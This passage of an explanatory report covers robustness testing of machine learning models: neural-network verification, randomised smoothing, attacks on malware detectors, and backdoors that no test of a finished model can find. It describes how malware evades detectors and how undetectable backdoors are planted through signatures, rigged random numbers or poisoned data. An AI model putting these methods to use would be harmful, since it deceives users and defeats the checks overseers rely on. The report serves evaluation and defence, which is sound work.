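5. Stop on finding an input that violates the property, or when every case ends in a contradiction. The contradictions prove that the property holds.

Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. Katz and colleagues proved one property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. For another property, Reluplex found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table.

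They also tested robustness around five inputs. For one of them, Reluplex found a harmful change when each input value could vary by up to 0.05, and proved that none exists at 0.025. Testing limits in between would narrow down the size of the smallest harmful change to any desired precision. That size is the d_i behind the robustness curve, and attacks alone can only give upper bounds on it.

### Why some networks defeat every verifier

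Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it. But an algorithm that could always quickly find a counterexample or rule one out would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a neural network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

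$$y=1-\max\bigl(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr)$$

If all three terms are 0, y is 0. If at least one is 1, y is 1. "Not a" is simply 1 − a, and a last node adds up the clauses. With 20 clauses, the output reaches 20 only if the input solves the puzzle, so a proof that the output never reaches 20 is a proof that the puzzle has no solution. (Some extra nodes deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

The result is about the hardest cases. It means a regulator cannot expect a verifier to settle every question about every network in a reasonable time, but many useful questions are much easier.

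### Bound propagation and the 2026 contest

Most current verifiers rely on bound propagation. They work through the network layer by layer and calculate a range that must contain each node's value. This is fast, but the ranges may be too wide. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range for the output is 0 to 2. The true maximum is 1, because one of the two ReLUs is always zero.

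A verifier using these ranges could not prove that the output stays below 1.5, even though it does. If the verifier treats positive and negative x separately, one ReLU is zero in each half, the output range shrinks to between 0 and 1, and the proof succeeds. The best tools combine such splitting with tighter, linear bounds and run the calculations on graphics processors.

Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers in an annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest one. Its main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

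| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Three tools each answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds per question, and their results were identical, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. For these networks, laboratories using different software would get the same result.

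A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest in the table, but in some of its 18 questions the attacker can change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet they contain operations that are harder to bound. The contest questions also don't represent typical inputs. For the transformers, the designers removed pictures that a simple verifier could certify or a standard attack could break.

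One benchmark in the contest came with certified accuracies for complete test sets. For each of six models, α,β-CROWN had spent up to 1,000 seconds per picture on 10,000 pictures. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, one model had a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6% of the pictures, so the model's robust accuracy on this test set lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. With the usual budget of 8/255, the corresponding model had a certified accuracy of 35.5% and 1.3% of the pictures were undecided, so its robust accuracy lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. That model would meet a pass mark of 30% but not one of 40%.

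The certified figure is low, though. The best CIFAR-10 model in the tests by Scionis and colleagues kept 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The certified model was trained in a way that makes proofs easier, and its clean accuracy is only 57.2%. At present a developer has to choose between a modest figure that comes with proofs and a much higher one that a better attack may lower. The proofs also take a lot of computing time. The unfinished attempts alone used about 35 days across the six models.

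### When a proof is wrong

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these cases came from one tool, which had a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The winner had one such case and the runner-up had none. The runner-up's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

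A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. In the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 pictures, while the winner reported 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks under the rules. But ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and nobody knows how many of its 77 extra proofs are valid. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark warn that it may not reveal false proofs, because they removed most of the pictures with adversarial examples.

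Rounding is a more basic problem. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds after each operation. A proof about the exact network can therefore be wrong about the one in use if an output is very close to the decision boundary. Verifiers often round in their own calculations as well. Reluplex did so for speed and checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

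In earlier contests, a counterexample could exceed the permitted limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the altered input to respect the limits exactly, and they ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the target by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on how a computer runs the network.

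These errors can be reduced. PyRAT, one of the leading tools, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The contest includes logic puzzles with known answers and networks with hidden counterexamples, which expose faulty verifiers. Its organisers want each tool to eventually output its proof in a form that other software can check. A conformity test could require proofs in this form, as well as a small safety margin around the decision boundary.

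### Randomised smoothing, step by step

The methods so far need the network's weights and depend on its design. Randomised smoothing treats the classifier as a black box of any size. Other researchers had proposed the technique, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it. They start from an ordinary classifier f and build a new one, g, which answers by vote:

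1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise to each. The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and σ is its standard deviation.
2. Let f classify every copy. The most common answer is g's answer.
3. From the share of votes for that answer, calculate a value p that the true probability of the answer under noise exceeds, except with a small, stated risk of error.
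4. If p is above one half, g's answer is certified within a radius R. Otherwise, issue no certificate.

With two classes, the radius is:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. The same formula holds with more classes if all the remaining probability goes to one other class. R is a Euclidean distance.

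The proof asks how badly f could behave, given only that it chooses the top class with probability p under noise. The worst possible f divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For this f, a change of length d lowers the probability of the top class from p to:

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the worst-case classifier, the winning class keeps more than half the vote as long as d is smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the worst-case classifier's vote changes just beyond R.

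### A radius that grows with the testing effort

A tester can't calculate the true probability for a neural network and has to estimate it from n noisy copies. Suppose that σ is 0.5, the accepted risk of error is 0.001, and all n copies get the same answer. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The smallest plausible p therefore satisfies pⁿ = 0.001, which gives p = 0.001^(1/n).

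| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Every row uses the same model and picture. A laboratory that runs 1,000 copies certifies a radius of about 1.2, and one that runs 100,000 certifies about 1.9. If the pass mark is a radius of 1.5, the model fails at the first laboratory and passes at the second.

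This disagreement is harmless, unlike the one between a weak and a strong attack. Both certificates are valid because each states a minimum, and the laboratory that did less testing reported the lower figure. A developer can get a better result with more testing, but the returns diminish quickly. Doubling the radius of 1.23 would take more than 16 million copies. A standard could make results comparable by fixing n, σ and the risk of error. Results would then differ between laboratories only because of the random draws.

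The risk of error applies to each picture. At 0.001, a test of 1,000 pictures may contain one false certificate on average.

### Certified accuracy, then and now

Cohen and colleagues certified an ImageNet classifier, which no other certified defence could do at the time.

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
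| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so clean accuracy falls. The radii are also smaller than they look. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of eight brightness steps to each of 1,000 pixels, but an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and changing them all by one step gives a distance of about 1.5. Even the certificate for a radius of 3.0 doesn't quite cover two steps on every value, far less than the eight steps per pixel commonly allowed for CIFAR-10.

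Later figures are higher but often use other measures of distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% on CIFAR-10 when the sum of all changes is at most 0.5, and 76.1% when it is at most 3.0. The best earlier results in its comparison were 69.8% and 29.2%. A total change of 3.0 can turn only three colour values from darkest to brightest, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness to an attack that spreads small changes over the whole picture. The method also replaces much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the model near each picture. Its figures therefore depend on that approximation, whereas those of Cohen and colleagues depend only on the number of samples and the accepted risk of error.

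A useless model can also have a high certified accuracy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is certified at every radius for each picture it gets right. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, such a classifier has a certified accuracy of only 10%. But if 95% of the inputs to a fraud detector are legitimate, a detector that never raises an alarm has a certified accuracy of 95%. A standard would have to set a minimum for ordinary accuracy as well, preferably for each class.

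### The certificate belongs to the modified model

Smoothing certifies only the vote g, so a company that certifies g but sells the original classifier f to save computing time has no guarantee for its product. The two can be very different systems. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the certified ImageNet system includes a network with 552 million parameters that removes noise from each copy of an image before a classifier with 305 million parameters processes it. Each certificate requires 10,000 noisy copies.

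This is more a matter of cost and honest labelling than a flaw in the mathematics. A conformity assessment can treat g as the product and check that the version on sale uses the same noise level and voting procedure as the version tested.

Another method certifies large networks without voting. It calculates a safe radius from K, the fastest rate at which the model's scores can change. CLEVER also uses K, but only estimates it from random samples. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds the network from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, so K is known to be at most 1.

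Earlier networks of this type mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer. Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier ones. The certificates involve no sampling and no accepted risk of error. But the method only works for networks designed this way from the start, so an assessor can't apply it to a finished product of another design.

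### PROSAC, a statistical pass test

A regulator may be content to know that attacks rarely succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, propose a test that gives a pass or fail verdict with a known error rate, and they present it as a way for providers to comply with the AI Act. The test has two parameters:

- α is the highest tolerable adversarial risk. This risk is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.
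- ζ is the highest tolerable probability that the test passes a model whose true risk is above α.

In the experiments, α was 0.10 and ζ was 0.05, so a model with a risk above 10% has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a model that passes is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what share of the tested models are unsafe.

The test starts by assuming that the model is unsafe and looks for enough evidence to reject that assumption. The tester runs the attack on pictures that were not used in training and counts the successes. A formula converts this count into a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability of seeing so few successes if the risk were above α. Since an attacker can choose the number of steps, the step size and other settings, the tester takes the highest p-value over a list of settings. The model passes if this value is at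 most ζ.

With 1,000 pictures, as in the experiments, the model passes if the most damaging settings succeed on about 80 pictures or fewer. The gap between 80 and 100 allows for sampling error. Trying every combination of settings would take too long, so a program searches for the most damaging one. Feng and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the pass threshold is made slightly stricter. In one check against all 100 combinations of two settings, the program produced a more cautious p-value than the full search.

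PROSAC deals well with sampling error, which most published robustness scores ignore, but it does not correct for weak attacks. Its guarantee covers one named attack, with one budget, one distance measure and a finite list of settings. If that attack relies on gradients and the model hides them, the model passes, and the 5% error rate is still correct for the risk as defined. The classifier that always gives the same answer also passes, with a risk of zero, because no attack changes its answer.

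Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the test controls false passes but not false failures, so it may reject safe models. A manufacturer would object to this more than a regulator would. Larger test sets would make false failures rarer.

### Which inputs and which attacks

A certificate for a test picture does not cover the next picture the model receives. Certified accuracy and PROSAC therefore describe the average over a population of inputs, and they do so only if the test set is a fair sample of that population. A hospital with a different scanner may have a different population.

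There are two ways around this. When a model has few input variables, a verifier can check whole regions of input values, as Katz and colleagues did for ACAS Xu. They also defined a version of robustness that applies to all inputs, but could prove it only for small networks. The other way is to issue certificates while the model is in use. If a smoothed model's answer for an incoming picture is certified within a radius of 1, the model would give the same answer to any original within that distance, so an attacker who changed the picture by less than 1 did not change the answer. The answer may still be wrong, and each certificate takes thousands of runs of the model.

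These averages make sense only if the set of inputs that an attacker can spoil has a well-defined probability. This may not be obvious, because the definition involves infinitely many possible alterations of each input. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) assumes that the probability is always well defined, and standard mathematics supports the assumption. If the attacker must stay strictly below the budget, the set is a union of open balls and therefore measurable. If the attacker may use the full budget, the set can be more complicated, but it is still an analytic set, and every probability distribution extends to such sets. The question has no practical effect on testing.

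The choice of attacks matters far more. A proof covers only the alterations specified in advance, so a certificate for faint noise doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign. Researchers have also certified models against other kinds of change, including poisoned training data. The 2026 contest had questions about camera movement, and the winner settled 99 of 100, but the movements were only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

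For text, the contest used two small networks that classify sentences. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence with the same meaning, converted each rewording into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The winner settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof covers every point in the box, but an attacker may think of a rewording that lies outside it. Some counterexamples may also not correspond to any real sentence.

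## Malware detectors: measuring without an agreed distance

A malware detector sorts files into harmless and malicious ones. Most research detectors use static analysis, examining a file without running it. Testers of image classifiers allow only small changes because a large one could change what the image shows. A modified program must still work, but the size of the change has no similar natural limit because the victim never looks at the program's bytes.

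### One feature removed, fifty added

DREBIN, a widely studied detector of Android malware, lists an app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. Each feature has a weight, and DREBIN flags the app as malware if the weights of its features add up to more than zero.

Take a hypothetical app that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Its score is 4, and the permission to send texts contributes 5 of that. An attacker could change the app in two ways:

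| Change | Features changed | New score | Does the malware still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission to send texts | 1 | −1 | No |
| Add unused code from a weather app, with 50 features weighing −0.1 each | 50 | −1 | Yes |

A test that allows changes to at most ten features would count the first change as a successful attack and would not include the second. The detector could therefore look weaker or stronger than it is.

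Counting bytes has the same problem. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that an attacker can change any number of bytes inside an HTML comment without affecting how the web page looks. But one wrong character in the address where a fake login page sends passwords can make the page useless to the attacker.

### From a list of features to a working program

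Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, separate two kinds of attack. A feature-space attack changes the numbers that the detector receives. A problem-space attack changes the program itself, and has to meet four kinds of constraint:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code but not removing it.
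- **Preserved semantics:** the program must still do what the attacker needs. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so testers rely on a set of checks.
- **Plausibility:** the program must look genuine to a human analyst.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change must survive ordinary clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

These constraints make it hard to hit a chosen list of features exactly:

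$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta$$

Here z is the original program, T the change to it, φ the step that extracts features, x the original features and δ the change the attacker wants to make to them. The last term, η, stands for side effects. For example, an inserted function call may need other code, which adds its own features, and these can raise or lower the score.

Unlike an altered picture, the result of a feature-space attack on a malware detector is only a list of numbers, and somebody still has to build a program that matches it. A successful feature-space attack is therefore necessary for a problem-space attack but does not guarantee one. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that some malware may have no working variant that evades the detector.

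Pierazzi and colleagues built such programs. They took pieces of code from harmless Android apps and inserted them into malicious ones. Each piece sat behind a condition that is always false, so it never ran, but static analysis could not easily recognise this. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 to attack DREBIN and Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features.

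The attack worked on 100% of the malicious apps that each detector had caught, excluding those on which the code-insertion software crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, so it would score as more robust on a distance measure, but it stopped none of these attacks, and the apps that evaded it looked about as ordinary as those that evaded the other detector. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by distance overestimates robustness. They tested the altered apps by starting them in an emulator, which would not reveal every broken function.

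### The same code fragments, different success rates

Later researchers adopted the four constraints and looked more closely at what a success rate measures. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate the changes an attacker can make from the strategy for choosing among them. A new attack may look better only because it has more changes to choose from.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, ran five attacks that could each add up to 100 code fragments to an app, drawn from the same collection of 33,280. Against the detectors without a built-in guarantee, inserting fragments at random succeeded 62% of the time on average. An attack that used knowledge of the model to always pick the most effective fragment succeeded 96% of the time. Two laboratories that agree on the permitted changes could therefore still get very different results by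 using different attacks.

A list of permitted changes also goes out of date. McFadden and colleagues trained a detector on the output of their own attack, which cut the success rates of two white-box attacks to below 17%. The protection weakened as they gave the attacker code fragments not used in training. A standard based on such a list would need regular updates, unlike one based on a pixel budget.

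Even the choice of malware affects the comparison. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked 5,330 apps when testing DREBIN but 4,108 when testing Sec-SVM, because Sec-SVM had missed more malware before the attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) recommends attacking only the malware that every detector in the comparison catches. This makes the success rates comparable but leaves out the malware that is hardest to detect.

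### A guarantee for additions of any size

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, define robustness without a distance. They call a detector robust if no sequence of permitted changes can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one. If the attacker can only add features, a monotone detector meets this definition. Its score f never falls when an attacker adds features A to a program's existing features S:

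$$f(S\cup A)\ge f(S)$$

In the example above, the weather app's features could not have negative weights, so adding them would not help the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector applied to suitably processed features.

The guarantee makes detection worse because a monotone detector cannot treat anything as evidence that a program is harmless. Herzog and colleagues found that making a standard neural detector monotone cut its F1 score from 37.5% to 13.1%. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

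Their own detector, MalSets, rates each feature separately on 200 internal scales and keeps only the highest value on each. An added feature can raise these values but never lower them, so only the last step, which combines them, has to be monotone to guarantee that adding features never lowers the detector's output. MalSets scored 38.4%, against 48.1% for the same design without the guarantee, and none of the five attacks succeeded against it. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes or disguises malicious features.

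Certificates based on distance have a different gap, since they cover only changes up to a fixed size. *RS-Del* (2023) adapts randomised smoothing to files and certifies a detector against up to 128 inserted, deleted or replaced bytes. For a 10-kilobyte file, such a certificate covers more than 10^606 variants, but not a variant with a 200-byte comment added.

### Transferability and a proposed resilience index

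Attackers who cannot see a detector's weights can build an attack on a substitute model and try it on the real one. An attack that fools both models is said to transfer. Nasr and colleagues studied transfer with Magika, a Google model that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Attacks that changed ten bytes and were built on one retrained copy of Magika fooled another copy 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the target model itself. Training several substitutes raised the transfer rate, so that rate depends on the attacker's resources as well as on the detector.

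Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, proposed using transfer attacks for automated robustness audits. They targeted a random forest, a detector that classifies programs by a vote among 200 decision trees and has no gradient for an attack to follow. They trained a small neural network to imitate the forest's answers, attacked the network, and tested the altered inputs on the forest. The data came from EMBER2018, a public collection of features from Windows programs. They used 9,693 programs for training and 1,195 for testing, about half of them malicious, and described each with 30 numbers.

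Alevcan and colleagues compared PGD, with ten steps, to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. FGSM had the higher success rate at all eight budgets, peaking at 52.9% compared with 45.2% for PGD. They attribute this to PGD overfitting to the substitute by exploiting quirks that the forest does not share.

The paper's figures give little support to this explanation. The paper reports a transferability score, which is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the substitute. The published scores imply a success rate on the substitute of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. If PGD were overfitting to the substitute, it should do better there than FGSM. The paper also reports that success on the substitute rises with the budget, which doesn't fit a constant 66%.

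They then combine several results into a resilience index from 0 to 100:

$$RI=100\left(0.4\,\frac{A_{\text{adv}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}+0.4\,(1-ASR)+0.2\,\frac{D+100}{200}\right)$$

A_adv and A_clean are the forest's accuracy with and without the attack, and ASR is the attack success rate. D is the change in how often a second detector, which looks for unusual files, raises an alarm. With the published inputs for a budget of 0.15, the formula gives:

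| Part of the index | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Attacks resisted | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| Second detector | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Total from the formula | 46.9 | 54.7 |
| Published index | 54.99 | 49.76 |

The published values are different and reverse the order, making the forest look more resilient to FGSM, the attack that caused more errors. The value of D is also inconsistent with its definition. The second detector's alarm rate fell by 11.34 percentage points, from 34.06% to 22.72%, but the paper gives D as −33.31, which is the relative change in per cent. Correcting D gives 49.1 and 56.9, which still don't match the published values.

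### Could the index serve as a regulatory test?

Alevcan and colleagues present the index as a measure of the resilience that NIST's AI risk management framework calls for. They also expect malware detectors in the AI Act's high-risk categories to need robustness tests, and recommend continuous automated audits with their software. A conformity test would need a defined quantity, a repeatable procedure, a known error and a justified threshold.

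The quantity is poorly defined, even apart from the arithmetic. The success rate counts every wrong answer after the attack, including files the forest misclassified before the attack and harmless files that became false alarms. It therefore equals one minus the accuracy under attack, so the first two parts of the index, which carry 80% of the weight, measure the same thing.

The attacks also alter a program's extracted features rather than the program itself, so they can turn a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a file has a digital signature, into a fraction. Alevcan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not convert the altered features back into working programs, and they describe their results as an upper bound on transferability. But their attacks changed each feature by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and a real attacker can change a file's size by far more than that by padding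 it. The success rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a real attacker could achieve.

The procedure is the best part of the proposal because the code is public, the random seeds are fixed, and a complete run takes less than 15 minutes on ordinary hardware. But public code can stop working. When Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) tried to rerun a published toolkit for certifying image classifiers in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, outdated software and memory limits stopped most of the tests. One accuracy figure, originally 35.87%, came out at 28%.

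With 1,195 test files, the sampling error of the success rate is about three percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how much the result would change with another substitute model or a stronger attack, and the experiment used only one substitute and one target. The significance test treats the eight budgets as separate trials, although all eight use the same files and models. Alevcan and colleagues recommend single-step attacks for large-scale testing because they are fast, but a detector that resists a fast attack may still fail against a slower one.

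The paper labels scores from 33 to 66 "moderate" without linking this range to any level of harm. Under FGSM, the forest classified 47.1% of the files correctly, slightly worse than a coin toss, but still counted as moderately resilient.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some researchers and practitioners doubt that such attacks are the right thing to test. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue that the threat models in research have moved away from what attackers do. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% tested on images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

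They also looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about half and collected 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos, changed the style of company names and misspelt words such as "password", none of which requires computing a gradient.

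Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how a given page was made. Their sample would also miss any page that fooled the detector completely, because it would not have been marked as uncertain.

An analysis of a 2021 evasion contest casts doubt on the number of queries as a measure of effort, a common measure that participants in the seminar reported by Biggio and colleagues had favoured. The two-person winning team needed only 320 queries but took 42 days. One person working alone came third with 608 queries in 12 days. Common Criteria evaluators also score time and expertise.

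Supporters of worst-case testing reply that a test should not depend on guesses about attackers' habits, which can change as soon as a defence blocks the easy tricks. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector. McFadden and colleagues add that a black-box test does not separate the detector's robustness from the difficulty of attacking it without access to its internals.

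This reply is convincing about what the attacker knows, but it does not settle what the attacker may change. A worst-case search covers only the permitted changes, and cropping a logo alters an image far more than any small pixel budget allows. To list the changes that should be permitted, evaluators need evidence of what attackers do. A worst-case search can then cover everything on the list.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that gradient attacks are practical but still rare. In October of that year, Nasr and colleagues wrote that there were very few cases of real adversaries using them to harm a production system. With Google's permission, they then showed that one would have worked on Gmail. They had white-box access because Gmail was running the version of Magika that Google had published. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika on 90% of files in seven common formats while keeping the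 files valid. In a test of the whole system, Gmail delivered a malicious PDF after they removed its file extension and altered some of its bytes.

Google has since deployed a defence developed in the study. Even an attacker with large resources now has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues accept that bytes are an imperfect unit for malware and use them mainly to compare defences. They wanted to make sure that Magika was no longer the easiest part of Gmail's protection to attack.

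## Poisoned and backdoored models: what tests of a finished model can miss

The tests described so far assume that an honest developer trained the model and that the attacker arrived afterwards. But an attacker who can influence the training data or the training process can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when an input contains a secret trigger. An ordinary accuracy test will almost never contain that trigger. A laboratory could search for it, but for some backdoors, researchers have proved that no practical search will find it.

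### A backdoor that works like a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, which also let a phone check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. The signer uses a secret key to produce signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The company proceeds as follows:

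1. Treat each input as a message m followed by a string z, stored in digits too small to matter.
2. Add a checker to the model that uses the public key to test whether z is a valid signature of m.
3. If it is not, let the original model h answer.
4. If it is, let the checker give whatever answer the company wants.

$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}\text{the company's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

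To use the backdoor, the company signs m with its secret key and replaces z with the signature. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to notice anything. If a random guess succeeds with probability 2^−128, a common level of security, a trillion test inputs have a total chance of about 3 in 10^27 of triggering the backdoor.

The construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

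Access to the weights only partly helps the tester. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even with the weights, no efficient program can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so a gradient attack such as PGD would miss the backdoor. But an inspector might recognise the checker inside the network, because this construction doesn't hide it. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

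### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction resists inspection of the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The developer draws the weights of the first layer at random and trains only the output layer. For a yes-or-no question, the model is:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\right)$$

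Here the gᵢ are the random weights, the bᵢ are random shifts and the wᵢ are the trained output weights. A malicious developer picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that each product gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(a+\tfrac12)\bigr)=-\cos(2\pi a)$$

The whole sum changes sign, so "no" becomes "yes". The weights look like ordinary draws from a bell curve to anyone without k. Distinguishing them from real draws is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction for one-layer ReLU networks assumes instead that nobody can efficiently find certain sparse patterns hidden in random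 data.

The developer can plant this backdoor by tampering only with the random number generator, while running the agreed training method on the agreed data. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, which also works on every other input. The signature version does not have this weakness.

### What the proofs imply for robustness tests

Suppose a training method always produces models without adversarial examples, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from a robust one, even though every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example.

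If a backdoor is undetectable, every efficient test must pass robust and backdoored models at almost the same rate. An efficient test that passed 95% of the robust models and only 10% of the backdoored ones could be used to tell them apart, so the backdoor would be detectable. Undetectable backdoors therefore rule out a general, efficient test that settles whether a finished model is robust.

Certificates for altered inputs remain valid, and a correct one also rules out a backdoor whose trigger lies within its radius. A verifier that never issues a false certificate therefore cannot certify a backdoored model at a radius large enough to include the trigger. It must also leave nearly all the honest models that look the same uncertified, so it returns "unknown" for both.

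Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the 2022 backdoor constructions that resist inspection of the weights cover only networks with one hidden layer. They also note that, in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the backdoor's. A suitable attack could therefore show that the model is fragile, even if it did not reveal the tampering.

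Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable in deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Their backdoor produces pairs of very different inputs to which the model gives nearly identical outputs, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the idea to pretrained models. Its proof compares the backdoored model with clean models made by adding random noise to a harmless model's weights, because nobody can describe the full range of weights that normal training produces. None of these proofs shows that a backdoored network is indistinguishable from a modern network with every layer trained in the usual way.

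All these attackers also control the weights or the random numbers. An outsider who can only add examples to the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers and enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model can learn this rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model.

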